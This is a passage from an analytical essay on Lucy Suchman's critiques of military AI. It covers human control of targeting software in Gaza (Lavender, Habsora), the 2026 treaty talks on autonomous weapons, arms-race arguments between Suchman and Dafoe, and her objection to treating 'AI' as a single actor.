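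Horowitz and Scharre, two American defence analysts whom Suchman cites, divided meaningful human control into three conditions in 2015. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Finally, the designers must have tested the weapon and the military must have trained the operators well enough for them to control it effectively.

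The roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey used a scale instead. He ranked arrangements by which steps the program takes and which the person takes:

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has no part in choosing the target | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack |
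| 4 | Selects a target | Has a limited time to veto |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Has no part |

Sharkey thought that only level 1, and possibly level 2, met the minimum conditions for meaningful control. Suchman quotes his scale with approval, but the idea of a configuration includes more than the scale does. Two armies could both be at level 3 while one gave its analysts a day and the raw intelligence for each target and the other gave them a name and a few seconds. An army could also move from good control to none without changing level, by raising the number of targets each officer has to approve.

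Suchman argues that judging how a rule applies to a case takes time, and that increasing automation keeps shortening the time available. She therefore fears that autonomous weapons would not merely bypass meaningful human control but "render it impossible". She sees the same problem in "launch on warning", the policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors indicate an incoming attack. She also doubts the military's promise of "human-machine teaming", since it works only if designers leave people as much time as they need.

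The claim is convincing when soldiers must respond at the speed of the enemy's machines. A crew cannot deliberate over each incoming missile, and Suchman's proposed ban excludes missile defences. The claim is less convincing for planned attacks, where software that searches a week of drone video in minutes could give an analyst the rest of the day to examine one house. An army can use the time it saves to examine each target longer or to attack more targets, and Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of that choice.

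### Target selection in Gaza

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and in the war that followed the Israeli army relied on software to find targets faster. One program, Habsora ("the Gospel"), points analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, and another, Lavender, rates people.

Suchman wrote a commentary on the war for the AI Now Institute, a research group, in January 2024, when only Habsora was publicly known. She noticed that the justification for such software had changed. Its advocates had promised precision and therefore better compliance with the law, but in Gaza, she wrote, the army needed an "unbroken stream" of candidate targets. She quoted the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as saying that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

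Figures from Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, support her account of the pace. Just Security quotes him as saying that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that in its 2021 operation the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates an increase of 72,900% by extending the daily rate over a whole year, but cautions that this compares targets produced, not airstrikes. The operation lasted eleven days, so the annual rate is hypothetical.

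Suchman concluded that the killing in Gaza had shown the promise of precision to be "a pretext". The death toll alone cannot establish that, because an army can also kill many people from a list that analysts draw up by hand. She described more than 25,000 dead as civilians, although the Gaza health ministry's count did not separate civilians from fighters. She had better support for her claim that outsiders did not know how the army checked its data, or what it counted as a "military object" or a "person of interest".

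Three months later Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported what six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call, a Hebrew-language news site. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army approved wide use of the lists without requiring officers to check why the program chose someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers knew the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

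The officers were all anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. The figure of 37,000 is a peak, and the 20 seconds is one officer's description of his own practice. The error rate came from an internal assessment that nobody outside the army has audited, and L'Orient Today later stated it more strongly, as "at least 10 percent".

Israel disputes the account. Tweakers' *'Israël gebruikt AI om doelen in Gaza te selecteren'*, a Dutch report that cites CNN, says the army did not deny that the tool existed but denied using it to identify suspected terrorists. The army called it a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In June 2024, according to Great Reporter, the army added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes". It said that, for Habsora, analysts investigate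 independently and an authorised officer then gives approval.

The army's description amounts to level 2 on Sharkey's scale, since the program suggests targets and people choose among them. The officers described level 3, with human approval that meant very little. Part of the gap is the usual difference between rules and practice. But the two sides also contradict each other about the rules, because the officers said nobody required them to look into the reasons for the program's suggestions.

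At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, it would take 100 officers about 46 eight-hour days, and the army could surely have found 100 officers. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes the officer who spent 20 seconds on each person as saying he handled "dozens of them every day". At that pace, even 90 a day would take half an hour. He may have had other duties or other steps to complete for each strike, but by these figures the software had not made careful review impossible.

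The officers described pressure from commanders for more and more targets, and a belief that checking added little. TRT World reports that the one who spent 20 seconds on each target felt he had "zero added-value as a human" and only rubber-stamped the names. This weakens Suchman's claim that speed itself removes control and supports her claim about configurations, since people using the same program could have judged each name if they had had an hour for it. According to Abraham, the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 had published a book in 2021, under the initials Y.S., that called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

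If 10% of the 37,000 names were errors, the list included about 3,700 people whom the army itself would not have counted as militants. This is not a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The 10% must be the share of listed names that were wrong, not the share of uninvolved people wrongly flagged. Fortune reports that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza, where more than two million people lived, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the uninvolved would have produced some 200,000 false names. To keep errors to 10% of the list, the program had to classify roughly 99.8% of uninvolved people correctly, and it would still have listed thousands of them.

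The reported review could have caught hardly any of these mistakes. Checking that a target is male removes a woman listed by accident, but not a man who shares a fighter's surname or uses his old phone. Great Reporter recounts that Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications describing methods that could link someone to an armed group through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address, though it could not fully establish what data Lavender used. People who have fled their homes often change phones and addresses. An officer would need to look at the evidence linking a person to an armed group to see the problem.

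Recognition errors may also have mattered less than the number of civilian deaths that commanders allowed per strike. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. If one of ten strikes under the lower limit targeted the wrong man, up to 150 bystanders could die within the rule, and the wrongly listed man would make 151. A program that never made a mistake would have prevented one strike and at most 16 of those deaths, leaving up to 135 within the limit. These are ceilings, not counts of the dead, but they show that most of the permitted harm came from the allowance, which no improvement in Lavender would have changed.

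Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before by producing targets quickly and giving mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. The claim about appearance fits the testimony about rubber-stamping. It is harder to establish how much of the killing depended on AI. If Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year is right, a shortage of targets once limited the bombing, and software removed that limit. The allowance for civilian deaths and the decisions to bomb people at home and to attack low-ranking members at all were human policy.

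The machine also seems to have changed how the officers felt about their part. One officer, who had lost people on 7 October, said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink doubt for related reasons that a "human in the loop" protects civilians. According to Utrecht University's summary of their research, they found that as computers speed up targeting, oversight shrinks and civilian harm grows.

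### Control over the war itself

If commanders' policies account for so much, it also matters who controls the commanders. Suchman took up this question in her 2025 chapter, written during the war in Gaza. Campaigners had asked whether an operator controls a weapon. She also asked whether citizens control the military institutions that fight in their name, and whether meaningful control might include refusing to use a weapon at all because the war is illegal.

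Her example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which the US National Security Agency asked for help spying on United Nations delegates. The American government wanted their votes for a resolution authorising the war. Gun told the police that she worked for the British people, not the government. The authorities charged her under the Official Secrets Act, but dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court. Neither the leak nor huge demonstrations around the world stopped the invasion.

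Suchman infers that control over force requires international institutions that can enforce the law during a war, and a way to hold governments accountable for starting one. She adds that the call for meaningful human control, though "vital", rests on the military's assumption that reason and command can govern war. In the long run she wants demilitarisation.

The Iraq war shows that a government can begin an unlawful war with people in full control of every weapon. A treaty on targeting software would not have prevented it. But the case is awkward for Suchman's remedy, because elected legislatures approved the war. The US Congress authorised it in October 2002 and the House of Commons voted for it in March 2003. Suchman can answer that the public and its representatives voted on false evidence, and that in the United States economic interests shape or override what voters want. She would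 then be arguing for better democracy, which is a much larger demand than a veto for citizens or parliaments. Better democracy also would not replace control over weapons, because an army can fight a lawful and popular war with machines that leave nobody time to think.

### Whether a regulator could use the idea

A regulator cannot derive a list of forbidden weapons from the concept of a configuration, because the same drone with the same software may be part of an acceptable arrangement in one unit and an unacceptable one in another. Suchman gives no threshold, such as a minimum time for each decision. A manufacturer could also use the concept to oppose a ban, arguing that no weapon is truly autonomous because people are always part of the arrangement, if only as the designers and the commander.

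The concept also seems to conflict with what she told the diplomats in 2016, when she treated autonomy as a yes-or-no property, because time, information and authority come in degrees. The working definition she used covers weapons to which people have delegated target selection and the use of force "in ways that preclude deliberative and accountable human intervention".

Much of this conflict disappears on a closer reading of the definition. It depends on whether people can still intervene, so it already describes an arrangement of people and machines, not a device. A law may also draw a sharp line through something that varies by degree, as a speed limit does. It is still difficult to decide where "preclude" begins. Lavender's reviewers could have refused a name, so nothing precluded intervention, but 20 seconds was too little time to deliberate.

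The 2025 chapter has a deeper inconsistency. In restating her testimony, Suchman again contrasts human autonomy, which copes without complete rules, with machine autonomy, which needs them. A few pages later she writes that autonomy is best understood as belonging to neither people nor machines individually, which undercuts the contrast her testimony relies on. She could reply that in Geneva she was meeting advocates of these weapons on their own terms, by asking whether a machine could do alone what they promised. Her claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians would then be an answer to those advocates, and her own position would be that autonomy belongs to configurations of people and machines.

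A regulator could still use that position to set conditions on use, starting with Horowitz and Scharre's three. A rule might also cap the number of targets an officer may approve in a day, give reviewers access to the underlying intelligence, and require a record of how long each approval took and what the officer looked at. Lavender would fail such a test if the officers' account is true and pass if the army's is, and the records would show which is true. The rule would be hard to enforce, because few armies would show those records to foreigners and a software update could remove the approval step without visibly changing the weapon.

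Campaigners have combined both approaches. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A rule against targeting people is easier to apply than a rule about meaningful control, because it depends on what the weapon attacks rather than on the configuration of people and machines.

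Neither ban would clearly cover the Gaza programs, because Lavender listed names and officers approved the strikes, however carelessly. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) accordingly places Israel's use of AI in Gaza under "military AI more broadly", separately from the autonomous weapons it says armies are now deploying in Ukraine. The ordinary law of war still applies to the strikes, including the duty to take feasible precautions. But a treaty limited to weapons that fire without approval would leave out the arrangement that best illustrates Suchman's argument, and an army could comply by keeping an officer to approve strikes.

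### The treaty talks after the 2026 review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. A group of government experts has been drafting a "rolling text", and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on it in September 2025. By the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding.

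In October, before the conference, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for treaty negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported prompt binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

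The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that states agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, by 2028. Under the new mandate, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol. Russia did much to weaken the result. According to the Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (InfoCom, 2026), diplomats told reporters that Russia's procedural objections had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled.

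Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute and campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking while these weapons "enable atrocities".

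Some observers and former military officials now say states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single government could block a text. But the countries that most want autonomous weapons could then decline to sign. Suchman thinks such treaties are still worth having. She wrote in the 2025 chapter that arms-control agreements have arguably had significant effects on what states regard as acceptable, even when key parties resisted them and many violated them.

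## The arms race and the claim that military AI is inevitable

Governments that oppose a ban on autonomous weapons can argue that their rivals will build them anyway. On 1 March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, published a 750-page report along these lines. The commissioners described a global competition between two "AI superpowers", the United States and China, and urged Congress to spend whatever it took to win. They also advised against supporting a global prohibition on autonomous weapons. Suchman published her reply on 31 March.

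### The commission's six premises

Suchman (2021), in *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, listed assumptions that she thought the commissioners had never defended, and objected to each:

1. *Security comes from military advantage, and military advantage from dominance in AI.* Suchman called this thinking "future conditional and wishful". In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, she added that the United States already spent as much on defence as the next ten most militarized countries together, and that its militarism may create some of the enemies it is supposed to deter.

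2. *The commission was independent.* Its members included current and former managers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and senior people from universities with large Pentagon grants. They had an interest in more spending on AI.

3. *AI is a coherent new technology.* Suchman considered it a convenient and "highly saleable" label for a set of statistical techniques.

4. *The United States is in an inescapable arms race with China.* The commissioners helped to create the race by taking it for granted, and did not discuss how to de-escalate it.

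5. *Any weakness in existing AI is a reason to invest more.* AI research has a history of failure wherever machines must deal in real time with open and changing surroundings, and money cannot solve every problem.

6. *Autonomous weapons are inevitable and serve American interests.* Nobody had shown that a machine could perceive, decide and act faster and more accurately than a person in a complex environment.

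These objections vary in strength. The commissioners' interests are a good reason to check their claims, but a former Google executive can still be right about China. The argument from AI's history of failure has weakened since 2021, as has her earlier remark about "highly constrained domains", although it is harder for a machine to work in a war zone than in an office.

Suchman told Hendrix that people talk about arms races as if they occurred naturally, when the talk and the investment it justifies produce them. Once officials accept that they are in a race, investment no longer looks like a choice. This objection does not depend on what machines can do. She saw the same circularity in the argument for autonomous weapons. The commissioners warned that AI would cut decision times from minutes to seconds and strain human cognition, and concluded that weapons needed more autonomy, which would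 shorten decisions further. Suchman instead proposed slowing war down through agreements that leave time for negotiation and second thoughts.

Mistaken beliefs have fed an arms race before. In the late 1950s many Americans thought the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. But Suchman gives no evidence about China, such as what its army is buying or whether it is reacting to American statements. If the Chinese army would automate anyway, the commissioners may have sped up the race, but they did not create it.

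### Who gains from inevitability

Schmidt made a similar case to general readers in *The Age of AI*, which he wrote with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Suchman reviewed it for The American Prospect (2021) with Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute. They noticed how often the book called AI inevitable. *The Age of AI* says that AI is "already ubiquitous", that nobody can uninvent it, and that attempts to halt it would "merely cede the future" to braver people. Whittaker and Suchman thought this had to be repeated because it was untrue. They argued that campaigns against facial recognition and the surveillance of workers had won significant victories, and that the public was beginning to see that it had a choice.

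The reviewers also described who would profit. The commission had recommended $40 billion in federal investment in AI, and most of the book's examples came from Google, its parent company or firms they had bought. Schmidt had just launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, modelled on a 1950s project that Kissinger led and used to argue for a vast expansion of military spending. Schmidt's organisation still treats the race as unavoidable. According to its *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), choices made before 2030 will determine whether America can win the "techno-economic competition", and time is running out to turn the country's technological lead into a lasting operational advantage.

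The campaigns that Whittaker and Suchman cite show that people can refuse AI at home, but they are weak evidence about weapons. A government deciding whether to automate its air defences has to consider what an enemy will do, while a city can ban facial recognition without fearing that another city will use it to attack.

### The hope of complete battlefield knowledge

A rival's automation is a threat only if it works. *Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman, 2022) examined American planners' hope that automation would give them a complete and continuously updated picture of the battlefield. Suchman traced this hope to the Cold War, when, as the historian Paul Edwards put it, American strategists imagined a "closed world" under a dome of technological oversight. During the Vietnam War, the United States planted sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a North Vietnamese supply route, and directed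 operations against it from a command centre in Thailand. Officials reported success, but independent observers and soldiers on the ground were much more pessimistic.

The current version is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the American services so that software can help commanders find and hit targets. Its supporters describe combat using the fighter pilot John Boyd's "OODA loop", in which a combatant observes, orients, decides, acts, and then observes again. Suchman objects that planners treat the world they observe as separate from their own actions. An army that bombs a district and then detects more hostility there is partly observing the results of the bombing, and a faster loop does not correct the mistake.

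She found the plan itself vague. In April 2021 Vice Admiral Jeffrey Trussler said of its strategy, "We're still working to define it." When companies asked the Pentagon's AI centre what kind of data to prepare, officials replied that this level of detail was not available. She also doubted the records that a machine might learn from. According to *The New York Times*, the Obama administration in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

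Her main case is a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a crowd gathered around them. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, could get air support only by claiming that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although no troops were there. The American pilots repeatedly questioned the order before dropping their bombs. More than 100 people died, most of them probably civilians. Better cameras would not have corrected Klein's false claim about the position of his own troops, but a system that tracked those troops might have exposed it, and such tracking is one purpose of the joint network.

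Robert Work, the commission's co-chair, argued, much as Arkin does, that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. He cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan, which found that misidentified targets caused half the strikes on people or places that forces should not have hit. Suchman answered that the benefit was unproven, as Work himself had said, which is a reason to test such weapons before using them.

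Suchman's article makes a strong case against the idea of military omniscience, but an arms race does not require omniscience, because an army gains from seeing a little more than its opponent or seeing the same things a few minutes sooner.

### What the Pentagon asks of universities

If spending helps create the race, the documents offering the money should contain some evidence of it. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals. David Widder was at Cornell University, and Sireesh Gururaja was a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University whose own work had some military funding.

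They started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense, and removing files in other formats left 7,187 PDF documents. They built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters to find recurring programmes, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They then closely read three recurring programmes of "basic research", meaning research without a particular use in view, and a selection from 101 search results for "AI" at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

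They found that officials steered even basic research towards war, and they argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about what their work helps to build. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship defined basic research as work "without specific applications" in mind, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for historically Black colleges suggested that a laser sensing technique might help to aim artillery.

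They call another pattern the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a technique, admit that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and ask for research to fix it. In 2021, officials noted the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results) at games such as chess and Go, but doubted whether it applied to practical problems. Suchman's fifth premise appears in actual funding calls in this form. But most research funding works this way, because funders pay for work on unsolved problems. The pattern is therefore evidence against the Pentagon only if officials never conclude that a technique has failed.

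In 2017 and 2018 officials wrote of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls for proposals ruled out its use. From about 2020 the tone changed. A 2020 call for social science research stated that, whether or not AI brings power, "the world finds itself in a race" to develop it. The paper found few public military successes to explain the change, and suggested that officials had adopted the optimism of the commercial world. One call cited the success of self-driving cars, which in 2020 were still in narrow trials. But the technology was also improving quickly, and driverless taxis have since gone into commercial service in several cities. Officials may therefore have been right to change their minds, even if they were following fashion.

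Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. In 2022 the Pentagon accounted for 41.2% of all federal spending on research and development, though less than a tenth of the Pentagon's share went to basic and applied research. The authors call their analysis indicative, and they studied invitations to apply for funding, not grants awarded or research done. Their analysis shows that the Pentagon takes the arms race as given when it asks universities for help, but not how much academic AI would have differed without the invitations.

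### Dafoe's reply

The most serious counterargument to Suchman's 2021 texts was published before them. In a 2015 article in *Science, Technology and Human Values*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition can select technologies regardless of what individuals want. He was defending "technological determinism", the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society. Scholars in Suchman's field mostly use the term as an insult. Dafoe now works at Google DeepMind, so Suchman's worry about vested interests applies to him, but his employer does not determine whether his argument is sound.

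His mechanism resembles natural selection. States and firms try out different technologies and ways of organising people around them. Some of these make their users richer or better armed. Competitors without them may lose wars, fall behind in trade, or copy the leaders. Eventually the arrangements that confer power become widespread, even if most people would have preferred a world without them. People still make choices, but choices that reduce their power tend not to last.

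Other research supports the part about copying. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Their claim is about technology in general, not specifically about weapons that choose their own targets.

Dafoe accepts that accounts like Suchman's can be right about particular places and short periods, while competition matters more over long periods and across many societies, so the two are often compatible. Schmidt and his fellow commissioners may well have shaped what the Pentagon bought in the 2020s, and most large armies might still have ended up using AI without the commission. Competition also leaves open many choices about how armies use AI. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with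 electricity, whose military effects were broad and slow to arrive. An army that had to adopt electricity did not have to adopt any particular electrical weapon. Similarly, a state could use AI for logistics, translation and missile defence, and still agree not to let machines select people as targets.

Selection also requires the less effective side to lose. The major powers have seldom fought one another since 1945, so an army can keep a useless weapon for decades. In peacetime, competition rewards whatever planners believe will work, and their beliefs come partly from people like the commissioners. A long war tests whether weapons work. Drones in Ukraine lose contact with their operators when the enemy jams the radio signal, so both sides have a strong reason, without any persuasion from Silicon Valley, to let drones steer themselves over the last stretch of the flight.

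The remaining disagreement is about incentives, and a simple ranking of outcomes makes it clearer. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to automate their weapons, and rank the results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Outcome for one state | If automating alone pays most | If mutual restraint pays most |
|---|---|---|
| It automates and its rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither automates | 3 | 4 |
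| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival automates and it does not | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, a state does better by automating no matter what its rival does, so both automate and end up worse off than if neither had. This race can start without any talk of a race, and a promise to stop does little without enforcement. In the second column, a state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or automating. In this case, a commission that announces an inescapable race can produce one, as Suchman says.

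Whether Suchman's or Dafoe's account better describes AI weapons depends largely on how much a state gains by automating alone. The better the weapons work, the greater that gain and the temptation to automate, and the more plausible Dafoe's account becomes relative to Suchman's. So although Suchman objects to the arms race without mentioning machine abilities, to show that restraint would last she needs either some doubt about those abilities or a treaty that states can enforce.

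States have shown restraint before. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before such lasers came into general use, under the same convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. They also banned biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed and secretly kept a large programme. Blinding lasers gave little advantage, so few states were tempted to cheat. Software that selects targets may give much more, and inspectors would find it harder to detect.

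### When a company refuses

Suchman's best evidence that military AI is a choice comes from Project Maven. Google employees objected when they discovered that the project was using the company's technology, and Google withdrew in 2018. Suchman told Hendrix that the protest had shaken people at the Pentagon and led to a wave of ethics guidelines. But Maven continued. The software company Palantir became the main contractor for its successor, and in 2024 won a $480 million Army contract.

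In a dispute in February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, saying current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. The following month Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the sudden military deployment of such tools "very surprising", because she thought much of the field did not consider them ready.

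Both episodes fit Dafoe's mechanism on a small scale, since a supplier that refuses loses the work to one that does not. A refusal by one company therefore does little to stop a technology that several companies can supply. If all the leading developers had refused together, the Pentagon would have had to compromise or build its own models, and either would have taken time. The episodes also support Suchman, because officials made decisions that no rival had forced on them. For example, the Chinese army did not require the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's two exclusions.

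### The race in the existential-risk argument

The existential-risk argument also relies on competition. Its fourth premise is that competition pushes developers to deploy dangerous systems before anyone has made them safe. The commissioners Suchman discusses treat the race as a reason to go faster, whereas Carlsmith treats it as one reason to expect disaster.

Hendrix asked Suchman about Bostrom's idea that the first nation to build a superintelligence would be impossible to conquer. She replied that many people in the field doubted AI would ever exceed human capacity. Her reply addressed what machines can do but not the competition between nations.

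Suchman's account of arms races is more relevant to the fourth premise, which requires only that competition does push developers and would hold even if they could have avoided the race. If believing in a race produces one, the premise is true as long as enough people believe in the race. Her objection does not refute the premise, but it implies that people could make the premise false by agreeing to slow down, which many who worry about existential risk also want.

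Her account is less comfortable for them in another respect, because warning that the first country to build superintelligence will be unbeatable also gives governments a reason to build it first. If Suchman is right about how arms races start, such warnings may help cause the race that the fourth premise describes.

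## Suchman's objection to treating AI as a thing that acts

Two public warnings in 2023 brought extinction into mainstream political debate about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety urged governments to rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September the president of the European Commission repeated the second warning to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026, *AI going rogue?*).

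Suchman objects that people who warn of extinction "from AI" reify it, treating a loose collection of techniques, firms and practices as a single actor that might act on everyone. She published this objection in the same year as the warnings, but part of it goes back to a paper about weapons ten years earlier.

### Program names that assume an ability

Sharkey and Suchman (2013), in *Wishful mnemonics and autonomous killing machines*, called for a ban on robots that choose and kill targets by themselves. They thought the main obstacle to a ban was the belief that engineers could make such robots more humane than soldiers. In their view, this belief was based more on the language people used about robots than on what robots could do.

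They took the term "wishful mnemonic" from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who complained in the 1970s about how his colleagues named parts of their programs. A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND, after what they hope it will do, can easily come to believe that the program understands. McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether it was still as easy to argue that the program understood.

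Their main example is Arkin's proposal to give a military robot "guilt". The robot stores one number, which goes up whenever people tell it that it has committed a violation. The rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = 0

V_guilt is the robot's current guilt value and Max_guilt is a fixed limit. Once V_guilt passes the limit, the robot has no permitted lethal actions left and stops firing. Sharkey and Suchman compared this to a thermostat that cuts out the heat at a set temperature, and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. That name does not imply that the robot feels sorry. They objected for the same reason to Arkin's claim that a robot that kept strictly to the laws of war would exhibit compassion.

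Such a device might still be worth having, since a weapon that shuts down after several errors is better than one that does not. Arkin also published the rule, so specialists could see what "guilt" meant. Sharkey and Suchman accepted that engineers could talk this way among themselves without much harm, but called it a "perilous basis" for legal and political discussion, because lawmakers might believe that a robot's conscience would restrain it.

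Two other examples in the paper show how one word can cover both an easy task and a hard one. The Israeli Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a radar signal, can discriminate in the sense that it checks the signal against a database of friendly ones, but it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft battery or on the roof of a hospital. An expert had also claimed that robots could calculate proportionality better than people. Sharkey and Suchman answered that a robot might choose the smallest suitable bomb for a given target, but that the hard part is deciding whether the military gain justifies the civilian deaths at all.

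This objection depends on whether a machine's mechanisms "actually support the functions named", so a program that did what its name promised would not be open to it. Calling a program a translator was wishful in the 1970s but no longer is. The 2013 objection is therefore partly scepticism about what machines can do, and it weakens as they improve.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe a newer form of the problem in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. They argue that words such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" have a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one, and that AI discourse draws on both. An engineer may use "agent" for a language model that runs in a loop and can use other software, while most people take the word to mean someone who acts for reasons. The engineer's claim can therefore be true and still lead listeners to believe something much stronger.

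In 2013, Sharkey and Suchman discussed the dangers of unlawful killing, killing for which nobody is accountable, and a robot arms race. On the arms race, they came closer to Dafoe than Suchman did in 2021, because they warned that if one state gained a strong advantage, little would stop others from following. They wrote nothing that year about human extinction or machines escaping control. The closest they came was to complain that science fiction, journalists and some roboticists depict robots as sentient machines that can reason and act "in ways superior to humans".

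### How "AI" became one thing

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asked a broader question. People argue about AI constantly, so how did they come to agree that there is an "it" to argue about? Her commentary appeared in a special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society*, whose contents Human-IST, a research institute in Fribourg, lists. Her colleagues there were studying public controversies about AI, and one article was called *AI as super-controversy*. She was warning them as much as the public. Her argument has six premises and a conclusion:

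1. The label "AI" covers the computational techniques that currently dominate the field. They extract statistical correlations from large sets of data by adjusting parameters in response to feedback.

2. The term suggests a specific object but escapes definition.

3. That vagueness serves the people who promote AI.

4. The category has hardened, so that people treat it as something they found in the world and forget that they made it.

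5. A stable category encourages further investment in the techniques that go by its name.

6. Controversy about AI confirms that AI exists and that it acts.

7. Critics who leave the category alone therefore risk strengthening it, and should study particular techniques, where people use them, whose interests they serve and what they do.

Suchman does not deny that the techniques exist or that they are spreading. Premise 1 comes from a sentence that Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, called a "great definition". That sentence slightly weakens her argument, because a set of techniques that can be described in one sentence is already fairly coherent.

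The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a better case that "AI" is incoherent by listing what has been sold under that label, including chess programs, translation, transcription, recommendation systems, face matching and software that claims to identify criminals from photographs. She calls lumping these together "part of the marketing pitch". Buyers who know that translation works may assume that the criminal-spotting software works too. However, a single language model can now translate, recommend and write programs, and some also transcribe speech and describe photographs, so "one piece of technology" is less misleading than it was for those uses.

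Suchman calls the vagueness of the term AI "strategic" because people unsure of its meaning are "left to assume that others know what it is". The AI Now Institute gives an example of how much the meaning of such a term can vary. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a machine with something like the full range of human abilities, but an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defines it as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

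A vague category can still refer to something real, though. "Cancer" covers many diseases with different causes and treatments, and a charity that speaks of beating cancer gains from the simplification, but cancer still kills people. The vagueness of "AI" is a reason to ask which systems a speaker means, and the speaker may have a good answer.

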